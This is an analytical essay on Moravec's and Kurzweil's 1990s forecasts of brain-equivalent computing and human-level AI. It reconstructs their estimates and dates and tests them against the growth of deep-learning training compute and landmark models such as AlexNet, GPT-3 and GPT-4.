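# The accelerating-returns forecasts of the 1990s, judged by the growth of deep-learning compute

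## What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted, and by what method

Accelerating-returns forecasts use the falling price of computing to predict when machines will match human intelligence. In the late 1990s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extended this trend, by then about a century old, to the year when an ordinary buyer could afford the computing power of a human brain. Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had worked on machine vision since the early 1970s. Kurzweil was an inventor whose teams had built machines that read print aloud and turn speech into text. Both expected this much computing power to become affordable in the 2020s or just before, and machines with human abilities to follow.

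Those dates have now passed or are close. Many forecasters today expect human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which seems to support the two men's forecasts. But the computing power used for recent AI grew far faster than the price of computing fell, mostly because companies spent more on it, and neither man's best-known hardware date relied on anyone buying a giant machine. Judging the forecasts requires reading what Moravec and Kurzweil wrote, because popular summaries tend to merge their dates for hardware with their dates for intelligence, and sometimes pair a date with the wrong estimate of the brain's computing power.

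### Units, and the shape of the argument

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Kurzweil counted "calculations per second". AI researchers now mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a rate, like MIPS, while FLOP alone is a total, such as the number of operations used to train a model. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters here because published estimates of the brain differ by factors of a hundred or more. Both forecasters used rates to predict when a machine would be fast enough to run a mind, and left aside the total number of operations needed to train one.

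Price-performance is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which Kurzweil described in an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2013) as the number of MIPS per dollar. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand, so price-performance grows about a thousandfold in a decade if it doubles every year, and in two decades if it doubles every two years.

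With these terms the method comes down to four steps:

1. Estimate brain-equivalent compute, the operations per second needed to do what a human brain does.
2. Extrapolate price-performance from its past record.
3. Choose a price at which such a machine becomes affordable, usually $1,000.
4. Assume that intelligence follows the hardware, at once or after some delay.

The first three steps fit into one line of arithmetic:

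date = start year + T × log2(B / (p × D))

B is the brain estimate, p the speed that a dollar buys in the start year, D the budget and T the doubling time. A tenfold error in the brain estimate or the budget moves the predicted date by only 3.3 doubling times. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole interval between the start year and the predicted date. The formula has no term for the fourth step.

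### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, got his brain estimate from the eye. He chose the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and because programmers had already written robot vision code that does a similar job. The retina's roughly 100 million neurons pass their results to the brain along a million nerve fibers. Each fiber reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, and the retina as a whole handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. That gives

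100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is by Moravec's reckoning about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying up gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The factor of 100,000 is the weakest part of the estimate. It is valid only if a given volume of tissue does as much useful computing elsewhere in the brain as in the retina, which nobody had measured. It is also a very round number. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, which puts its volume below 0.05 cubic centimeters and the ratio somewhere above 30,000. Scaling by number of neurons would have given a much lower estimate. With 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, the ratio is 1,000, which puts the brain at 10^12 instructions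 per second.

Moravec had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts, he recalled that this had given him 10^13 operations per second, and that he switched to volume in the 1990s because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper do not reproduce the 10^13, so the earlier calculation must have used somewhat different inputs. Both scaling rules are defensible, but on the 1998 numbers the choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of 100, or about ten years of progress at a doubling every 18 months.

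Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second is an estimate of the computing power needed to run efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, not to simulate a brain cell by cell. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, since a real one can emit 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. Anyone who thinks the fine detail of neurons matters to thought will want a much larger number.

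One of Moravec's two cross-checks was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two players equals, as they nearly were. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If his brain estimate had been ten times higher, the fraction would have been 1/300, which would have sounded about as plausible.

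The other check compared memory with speed. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. At that ratio, this matches the estimate of 100 million MIPS, though the byte per synapse is itself a guess.

### From brain estimate to date

To trace the price trend, Moravec plotted 150 computing machines built between 1900 and 1997. By his account, capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months. He knew that semiconductor engineers were warning of an end to miniaturization, and he expected existing chip techniques to last about another decade before components that exploit quantum interference began to take over.

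In the paper, Moravec predicts that computers suitable for humanlike robots will appear "in the 2020s", and that 100 million MIPS will reach home computers "before 2030". He does not print the calculation, but he gives enough information to redo it. He writes that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer in 1990. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 26.6 doublings. At the 1980s pace of one doubling every 18 months, home computers would reach that speed at the very end of 2029. At one every 12 months, they would have reached it around 2017, and at the postwar pace of one every two years, around 2043. His published date therefore matches the 1980s pace continued over the whole period, and is much more cautious than a forecast based on the yearly doubling he thought he was seeing at the time.

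Moravec's forecast depends heavily on the $1,000 threshold, which he defended on economic grounds. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate. He expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough. But he thought nobody would use them for artificial minds, because "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available" and physicists had better uses for the machines. Artificial minds would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". He did allow that supercomputers at the factory, with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot, would learn from large data sets, and that cheaper machines would then run the result.

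Moravec's first estimate of this threshold, written up in 1974, was 10^12 operations per second, according to his 2004 account. He imagined reaching it within ten years by wiring together a million of the new microprocessors, in an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he had dropped that idea and instead expected a supercomputer to reach the threshold in about 20 years. In *Mind Children* (1988), he raised the requirement to 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations per second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would meet it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. These dates imply that price-performance doubles every 18 months, since the price of the same computing power falls by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years.

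Moravec's own later summaries of *Mind Children* differ a little from this. In the preface to his next book, posted as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled promising humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which means 2028. His 2004 history also gives a price of $10,000, with a date of 2020 or 2030. At the pace he assumed, the price of a given amount of computing power falls tenfold in about five years, so the versions roughly agree.

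Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, which added fewer than seven doublings to the growth in computing power per dollar that his forecast required. Cutting the assumed budget from billions of dollars to $1,000 added more than twenty. The forecast slipped from the 1980s to the 2020s largely because he stopped believing that anyone would pay billions for the machine.

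### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil used the same four steps and added a theory of history. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies such as computing improve exponentially, at a rate that itself rises, because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century. He found a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he was writing. He considered integrated circuits only the fifth technology to sustain this trend. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

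He also supplied a small mathematical model, which he set out most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing speed per unit of cost and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c1·W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed, dW/dt = c2·V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, he adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and lets them grow exponentially too: N = c3·e^(c4·t). Knowledge now grows as dW/dt = c2·N·V, and the solution has the form

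W = W0 · exp[(c1·c2·c3 / c4) · e^(c4·t)],

a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The acceleration thus comes from rising expenditure on computing as a whole. Nobody has a unit for W, and Kurzweil chose the proportionalities for simplicity, so the model offers a reason for the shape of the curve and cannot by itself produce a date.

For the date he fitted a curve to his data:

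log10(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In this formula the doubling time is about 14 months in 2000 and 11 months by 2023. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, the curve would reach 10^16 calculations per second in 2026, only about three years later than Kurzweil's date. If it had gone back to two years, the curve would reach that level around 2044. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil also counted, from 2000 onward, a simplified kind of neural-network calculation that he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary one, and he estimated that this saved about six years.

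Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its neurons and their connections, rather than from the retina as Moravec had. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 2×10^16 calculations per second, which he called conservatively high. This is 200 times Moravec's figure.

Secondhand accounts often pair Kurzweil's estimates with the wrong dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, in 2019. The 2001 essay keeps that estimate but gives two dates, "around 2020" in the running text and "around the year 2023" in the list of results from his model. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil lowered the requirement to 10^16, enough to reproduce what each brain region does, and kept the 2023 date. He estimated that simulating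 every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he returned to 2×10^16 and "around 2020". By his 2024 book, he had lowered the estimate to 10^14, Moravec's number.

Kurzweil's 2023 date did not come from his lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, although the two are now usually cited together. He could keep the date when he lowered the estimate because the curve from his formula crosses 10^16 calculations per second near the end of 2022 and 2×10^16 in the autumn of 2023, and both are "around 2023".

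| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Price of machine | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10^12 | A few billion dollars | About ten years, with a crash program | The same |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million; $1,000 | Before 2010; by 2030 | About 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | About 2038 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2029 |
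| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 | Around 2020; around 2023 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | Around 2023 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 | Around 2020 | 2029 |

Kurzweil said that if his estimate of the brain's computing power was off by a factor of a thousand, the date would slip by nine years, and if by a factor of a million, by seventeen. These figures follow from his formula, but the delays are short only because his curve is so steep. At a constant doubling time of two years, a thousandfold error would delay the date by twenty years and a millionfold error by forty. A forecaster who overestimates the pace of growth will therefore also underestimate how much an error about the brain could delay the date.

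### The dates for intelligence

The hardware dates are forecasts of computing power, not of human-level AI. Moravec expected "humanlike competence in thousand-dollar computers in forty years", which from 1998 means about 2038, a decade or so after his date for the hardware. Quoting him as predicting human-level AI in the 2020s confuses the two dates. He imagined four generations of general-purpose robots, starting around 2010 and each lasting about a decade, with abilities he compared to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. In his 1998 paper, he allowed another half century for the most demanding human skills, including locomotion and social interaction.

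In 1999, Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he repeated it in 2005. His criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps that date and also keeps 2045 as the date for what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times.

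Kurzweil based the 2045 date on the whole world's yearly spending on computing, about $10^12 by 2030, rather than on what one buyer gets for $1,000. AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation from the 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, when $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second, the world's spending would add at least 10^26 calculations per second of capacity each year, which is his estimate for all living human brains together. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when the capacity added each year would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity rather than equal to it. The billionfold figure also requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, but the book's appendix puts that at around 2049.

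Moravec and Kurzweil differ on how to get from hardware to intelligence. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." He blamed AI's slow progress on the roughly 1-MIPS machines its programs had run on for thirty years. He expected programmers to find the methods some time after they had powerful enough machines.

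Kurzweil called adequate hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from a separate effort to reverse-engineer the brain, which he thought would also progress exponentially. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY* he said that many observers already accepted his forecast that the hardware would arrive in about twenty years, and that the software was the controversial part. Moravec's forecast depends almost entirely on computing power, so evidence about computing power tests it more directly than it tests Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's forecast could still come true with late hardware if the software came early, but it could also fail even if all his hardware predictions were correct.

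### A true conclusion from a false step

In the late 1990s, Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, yet their dates for when hardware would match it were only about a decade apart. Kurzweil gave the higher estimate but the earlier date, because he projected faster growth in computing power. At most one of the two estimates can have been about right, so at least one of the men could have been badly wrong about the brain and still have named a good date.

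A forecast can likewise get the date right while its assumptions are wrong. Suppose price-performance had doubled only every two years from 1990 on. Moravec's $1,000 machine would then arrive around 2043, far too late for his forecast. But a company willing to pay $10 million would have had the same computing power by about 2017, and researchers using it might have built a humanlike AI well before 2038. Moravec would have overestimated how fast computing gets cheaper, but his mistaken assumption that nobody would devote so expensive a machine to imitating a person would have hidden that error from anyone who checked only the date.

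The reverse can also happen, with $1,000 computers reaching 10^14 operations per second on schedule but having no useful program to run. A forecast of this kind therefore needs separate checks of its date and of each step in the reasoning that led to it.

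## The case that hardware was the bottleneck

The fourth step of the method, the assumption that intelligence follows the hardware, faced an obvious objection in 1998. AI researchers had worked for half a century, and by Moravec's own reckoning their machines barely matched insects. Many researchers expected full intelligence to take centuries. Moravec answered with a history of the computers they had used. If a lack of computing power, more than a lack of ideas, had held AI back, then the slow progress of the past fifty years was a poor guide to the next fifty. This is the hardware-bottleneck thesis, and many people think deep learning has confirmed it.

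### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec wrote that between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS". The first figure agrees with the growth rates he gives elsewhere. Doubling every two years for twenty years, then every 18 months for ten years, gives a factor of about 104,000.

Shrinking budgets explain the second figure. In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their sponsors, but after Sputnik the US government wanted to avoid more technological surprises and kept funding AI at a moderate level. The money bought machines that cost a few million dollars and also ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Funding became scarcer around 1970, and the main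 laboratories spent most of that decade on aging PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a VAX for $100,000, by the middle of the decade a researcher could have a personal Sun-3 workstation for about $10,000, and by 1990 a home computer cost $1,000. All three ran at about 1 MIPS.

In *The big freeze*, a chart from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) attributes the standstill to funding that fell while the number of computers in AI research rose, so better chips gave the field more and cheaper machines of the same speed. He also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. His list of prices roughly supports him. Prices fell from a few million dollars to $1,000, a factor of a few thousand. Adjusting for inflation and for the somewhat slower machines of the 1960s raises that to tens of thousands, not far short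 of the missing factor of 100,000.

After 1990 the computing power available to individual AI programs doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Over the same years programs began to read print reliably, transcribe continuous speech and steer vehicles across country. In at least two areas, theorem proving and robot vision, programmers had a working method and lacked only a faster machine. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The same run would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS. Robot vision programs could pick out solid objects in a cluttered scene, but they needed an hour or so at 10 MIPS. A 10,000-MIPS computer would do an hour of this work in under four seconds, which is fast enough for a robot to use.

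### Chess as a control group

Computer chess escaped the standstill. A winning chess program was worth millions of dollars in free advertising, so from 1960 onward IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel took turns lending their best machines to chess projects. In Moravec's data, the ratings of chess programs rose from 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700, the world champion's level, in 1997. The number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-million-fold over the same period. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was 6,000 times what an ordinary AI project had in 1998. At one doubling a year, the rest of the field was twelve or thirteen years behind.

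So the branch with fast hardware advanced steadily, and the branches without it mostly did not. This is a flawed controlled comparison, partly for reasons that appear in Moravec's own account. The prestige of chess attracted talented programmers and machine designers as well as machines. Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and careful tuning of how programs score a position. If speed alone had produced the 1,900-point rating gain, each doubling of speed would have added about 80 points, but the historical record does not show how much of the gain came from speed. Measuring that requires experiments that vary hardware and software separately.

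Chess also suits a fast machine unusually well. Its rules are exact, and a program that looks further ahead nearly always plays better. Nobody in 1997 knew whether faster computers would improve conversation or common sense in the same way. Moravec believed that two other fields that had kept access to the largest computers, oil exploration and the analysis of spy-satellite images, were also flourishing. Much of that work was secret, so these examples add little to the case.

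The history also poses a problem for his forecast. Computing became cheaper throughout the thirty years, but AI programs got no faster because the money spent on each one fell almost as quickly. Chess advanced faster than the rest of AI because sponsors spent more on it. If spending explains the difference, AI should speed up whenever somebody decides to pay for bigger machines, whatever a $1,000 computer can do by then.

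### From hand-coded knowledge to learning

Moravec noticed that faster machines also changed which kind of program worked best. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples. Speech recognition also moved toward learning, and Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Programmers' shortcuts worked better than learning when computers were slow, but with a hundred times as much computing power, programs had more adjustable settings than any programmer could tune, and learning did the job better.

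Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, generalized this pattern in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. In chess, deep search beat programs that encoded how masters think. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced the edge detectors and geometric shapes that researchers had designed.

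Sutton argued that a researcher's computer hardly changes over the few years of a project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first and satisfies the researcher. But over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use it. He identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows, and he traced the whole pattern to the exponential fall in the cost of computation.

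Sutton's essay supports Moravec and Kurzweil's view that more computing leads to better AI, but it gives no threshold, comparison with the brain or predicted date. Someone who accepts all of it could still expect human-level AI to need a million times more computing than a brain does. The essay is also about which methods succeed, and researchers still had to invent those methods. Search that could handle Go and networks that could learn to recognize images each took decades of work. Sutton chose his four fields knowing how they had turned out, though they were central problems in AI and therefore obvious examples.

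### The 2020s as a delayed test

The 1990s forecasts could not be checked for about 25 years. Interest faded in the 2000s, when processor speeds stalled and AI produced few impressive results, even though events in that decade could not disprove forecasts for the 2020s. A few readers continued to take the idea seriously, including Shane Legg, who discussed such extrapolations on his blog and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

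Many people who expect human-level AI soon think that what happened next confirmed the method. AI servers reached a speed that could plausibly match a brain, and almost immediately companies built systems that talk, write and program in a recognizably human way. In 2023 an AI commentator who posts as "roon" declared Kurzweil "vindicated again", above a cartoon showing brilliant AI research as a mask and Moore's law as the face behind it.

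Capable language models appeared at about the time AI hardware reached the speeds that Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated for the brain. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip released in 2017, could perform a little over 10^14 low-precision operations per second at its peak, which matches Moravec's figure. A server with eight of the company's H100 chips, released in 2022, could perform almost 10^16, Kurzweil's figure from 2005. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write pages of passable prose, in 2020, and ChatGPT in late 2022. These servers cost hundreds of times more than $1,000, so the timing supports the hardware thesis more than it supports either man's price forecast.

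The time earlier computers would have needed to train the same systems is better evidence than a coincidence of dates, because much else changed between 2017 and 2022. The table gives that time for three landmarks: AlexNet, the image-recognition network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012; GPT-3; and GPT-4, released in 2023. AlexNet took about 5×10^17 operations to train and GPT-3 about 3×10^23. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2×10^25. The times are calculated as if each machine ran at full speed without a break and one instruction equalled one FLOP.

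| Computer | AlexNet | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI machine, 1960–1990 (1 MIPS) | 16,000 years | 10 billion years | 600 billion years |
| Typical AI machine, 1998 (500 MIPS) | 30 years | 20 million years | 1 billion years |
| Largest supercomputers, 1998 (about 3 million MIPS) | 2 days | 3,000 years | 200,000 years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2008 (10^15 FLOP/s) | 8 minutes | 10 years | 600 years |

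Nobody could have trained the language model GPT-3 in 1998 at any price, and in 2008 training it would have occupied the world's fastest computer for a decade. A better method might have reached the same ability with less computing, but someone who thought of GPT-3's design in 1998 could not have found out whether it worked. Researchers learn which ideas are good by trying them, so slow hardware also delays the discovery of better methods.

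AlexNet is a more mixed case. Its basic design, the convolutional network, and its training procedure both date from the 1980s, but an ordinary AI laboratory in 1998 would have needed thirty years to train it. This fits Moravec's account very well. However, one of the big supercomputers of 1998 could have trained it in two days, so fast enough computers existed, but AI researchers did not have access to them.

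Researchers in 1990 lacked large datasets as well as fast chips. AlexNet was trained on more than a million labeled photographs from ImageNet, a dataset that researchers collected from the web and first published in 2009. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, most of them from web pages. Cheap computing helped to create the web, but a faster processor in 1990 would not have supplied either dataset. Because large datasets and fast chips arrived together, it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to hardware alone.

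The order in which machines acquired abilities suggests that data mattered a good deal. Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Machines did master chess early, but conversation, a large part of social interaction, became feasible for them well before everyday manual work. If computing power alone decided the order, machines should have acquired skills that make similar demands on the brain at about the same time. People have written down enormous amounts of language but left no comparable record of what their hands do.

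The forecast also doesn't specify whether AI's effect will grow suddenly or over decades around the threshold. A compute extrapolation implies only that the effect will be small when computers are far weaker than brains and very large when they are far stronger. Convincing conversation from a home computer in 1995 would have counted against the forecast, as would useless AI on machines a million times faster than a brain. Steady improvement during the 2010s and 2020s is compatible with almost any version of it.

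### A lifetime of thinking

The comparison can be made more exact by using totals instead of speeds. Suppose that a brain performs between 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's estimate, and 10^16, Kurzweil's from 2005. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. A person of thirty has then used

10^14 to 10^16 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 operations.

GPT-3's training compute falls near the bottom of this range, and GPT-4's lies just above the top. So language models began to write and converse passably when they were trained with about as much computing as a person uses in growing up. The calculation uses brain estimates that Moravec and Kurzweil published long before these models existed, and nothing guaranteed that its inputs would agree. If a brain needed far more computing than they supposed, or if artificial networks learned a million times less efficiently than living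 ones, the totals for the models and the brain would probably have been far apart.

A similar calculation can be made for a honeybee, which has about a billion synapses. If each performs 100 operations per second over the roughly one million seconds a bee takes to mature, the total is 10^17, a fifth of what AlexNet used. But AlexNet sorted photographs into a thousand categories, while a bee flies, navigates and forages. We have no common scale for comparing these abilities, so a match in operations is hard to interpret. The same problem arises when comparing GPT-4 with an adult.

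A larger problem is that Moravec and Kurzweil were estimating the computation needed to run a mind, while the sum uses the computation needed to train one. Running a language model takes much less. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. People speak at about three tokens a second. At that pace GPT-3 needs about 10^12 operations per second, so a like-for-like comparison falls short of Moravec's estimate by a factor of 100 and Kurzweil's by a factor of 10,000. Graphics cards for home computers reached that speed in 2008, though they had nowhere near enough memory to hold the model. The gap with Moravec's estimate would close if talking occupied a hundredth of the brain, but that assumption has as little measurement behind it as Moravec's assumption that chess occupied a thirtieth of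 Kasparov's.

In 2008 the world lacked the trained model, and training GPT-3 took as many operations as running it at speaking pace for some 10,000 years. Moravec came close to seeing this. He expected factory supercomputers to train his robots, and he noted that the speech and text programs of his day had taken months or years to train. If the robot performs 10^14 operations per second, a factory machine 1,000 times as powerful performs 10^17, and four months of training comes to 10^24 operations, in the middle of the range. But he never did this calculation, and his forecast date rests entirely on the price of the computer inside the robot.

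A person and a model can also use similar total computation while learning in very different ways. A person hears or reads perhaps a billion words by the age of thirty. GPT-3 processed several hundred times as many and used far less computation on each. The two totals are close partly because these differences cancel, and the 1990s forecasts gave no reason to expect that they would.

The other weakness is that the predicted range is wide. In years of brain time, GPT-4's training amounts to about 60 years at Kurzweil's figure and about 6,000 at Moravec's. Someone in 2012 might have known that AlexNet's compute was too little for a humanlike system and thought the right amount was equally likely to fall in any power of ten from 10^18 to 10^30 operations. On that assumption, a range two powers of ten wide would include the right amount by chance one time in six, so the match is mildly surprising.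 But the two men's writings also contain other brain estimates, from the 10^12 operations per second that Moravec's neuron counts imply to Kurzweil's 10^19 for a detailed simulation. Over thirty years, those give 10^21 to 10^28 operations, a range that would include the right amount by chance more than half the time.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 were also chosen for the comparison in hindsight. By outside estimates, the largest training runs passed 10^26 operations in 2025, more than ten times the top of the range, and many forecasters still put human-level AI a few years away. The match marks when machines became fluent in conversation, an earlier milestone than the human-level AI that Moravec and Kurzweil were trying to predict.

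## The case that the date was right and the mechanism wrong

Since 1999, Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029. In *clarification from ray kurzweil*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2024) published an email in which Kurzweil defined the target as AI "that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can" and added that matching the best human poets might take longer. Such a system could appear on time by a route that Kurzweil's argument left out, and many people would still conclude that his method had worked. Moravec's date for humanlike machines, about 2038, is still too far off for this test, so the case mainly concerns Kurzweil.

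Reviewers and essayists have made parts of this case. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, grants that many of his claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". Its reservations are mostly about politics, inequality and energy, and barely address how AI came to work. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written twenty years after *The Singularity Is Near*, comes closer to the case, concluding that Kurzweil usually saw the direction of change correctly but expected it too soon, and that computing has become cheaper much more slowly than he predicted. In contrast, Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity is Nearer* includes an endorsement that calls his methodology "right on the money", though a publisher has little reason to print critical comments.

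Nobody seems to have joined these parts into a single argument. A reconstruction would run as follows:

1. Human-level AI arrives in about the year that Kurzweil named.
2. He derived that year from cheap brain-equivalent hardware and from software modeled on the brain.
3. The AI that arrives owes more to companies' spending on very large machines, and to networks that nobody modeled on brain scans.
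4. His derivation therefore does not explain why the date was right.

The second and third steps depend on how specifically one describes the mechanism. "More computing leads to better AI" is a mechanism, but like Sutton's essay it gives no date. Kurzweil needed more specific claims to get 2029, so those are the ones to check.

### What would earn the method credit

Forecasters' dates for human-level AI are spread across this century, so somebody was likely to be right by luck. A method deserves more credit than a lucky guess if its intermediate predictions also hold, because each of them was a separate chance to fail. The causes it names should also be the ones that produced the result. And if AI had been going to take twenty years longer, the same method should have given a later date.

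Kurzweil's intermediate predictions have a mixed record. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports two reviews by volunteers from the online forum LessWrong. The volunteers checked 172 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 and judged 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often too early rather than wrong about the direction of technology. Most of these predictions had little to do with the route to human-level AI, so the percentages are only a rough guide to his method, and the lateness matters more. If the intermediate steps keep arriving late and human-level AI still arrives on time, something outside his forecast has probably made up the delay.

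According to the same essay, one of the delays was in the price of computing. By Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the 10^16 calculations per second that he had predicted for 2023. He can answer that 10^14 is enough. In a self-interview on the *About the Author* page for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, he explained that his 2005 estimate for the brain was a range from 10^14 to 10^16, and that his newer research again pointed to the bottom of it. He chose the lower figure long before 2023, so he did not simply move the target after missing it. But with a range that wide, the hardware date can be right even if the price forecast is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

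If chips had become cheaper exactly as they did but nobody had paid for giant training runs, Kurzweil's formula would still give the same hardware date, because it contains only the price of computing and a fixed budget. The large training runs, however, would have come much later. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months once deep learning took off. GPT-3, in 2020, took about 600,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet had in 2012, or a little over 19 doublings. At the older pace, those doublings would have taken 32 years, and a training run the size of GPT-3's would have come around 2044. Better algorithms might have brought the same abilities sooner, but probably still years later than they actually came.

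Kurzweil's mathematical model included society's growing spending on computing, which sped up the design of cheaper computers. It did not account for one laboratory using that money to buy 10,000 computers and train a single system.

Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for intelligence between 1999 and 2024, even though he moved the hardware date by about four years, cut his estimate of the brain's computing speed by a factor of 200 and gave deep learning a central place in his account of AI. The date was probably always a broad judgment that he used the calculations to support, although the effects of these changes might happen to cancel out.

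### The route through the brain

Kurzweil's date depends on software more than his emphasis on $1,000 computers suggests. His 2001 essay predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010, which was a good forecast. In 2012 the fastest one, IBM's Sequoia, ran at about 10^16 calculations per second, half the essay's figure for the brain. So by his reckoning, a national laboratory would have fast enough hardware almost twenty years before 2029. Cheaper machines would let more people experiment in the meantime, but the laboratory would lack only the software.

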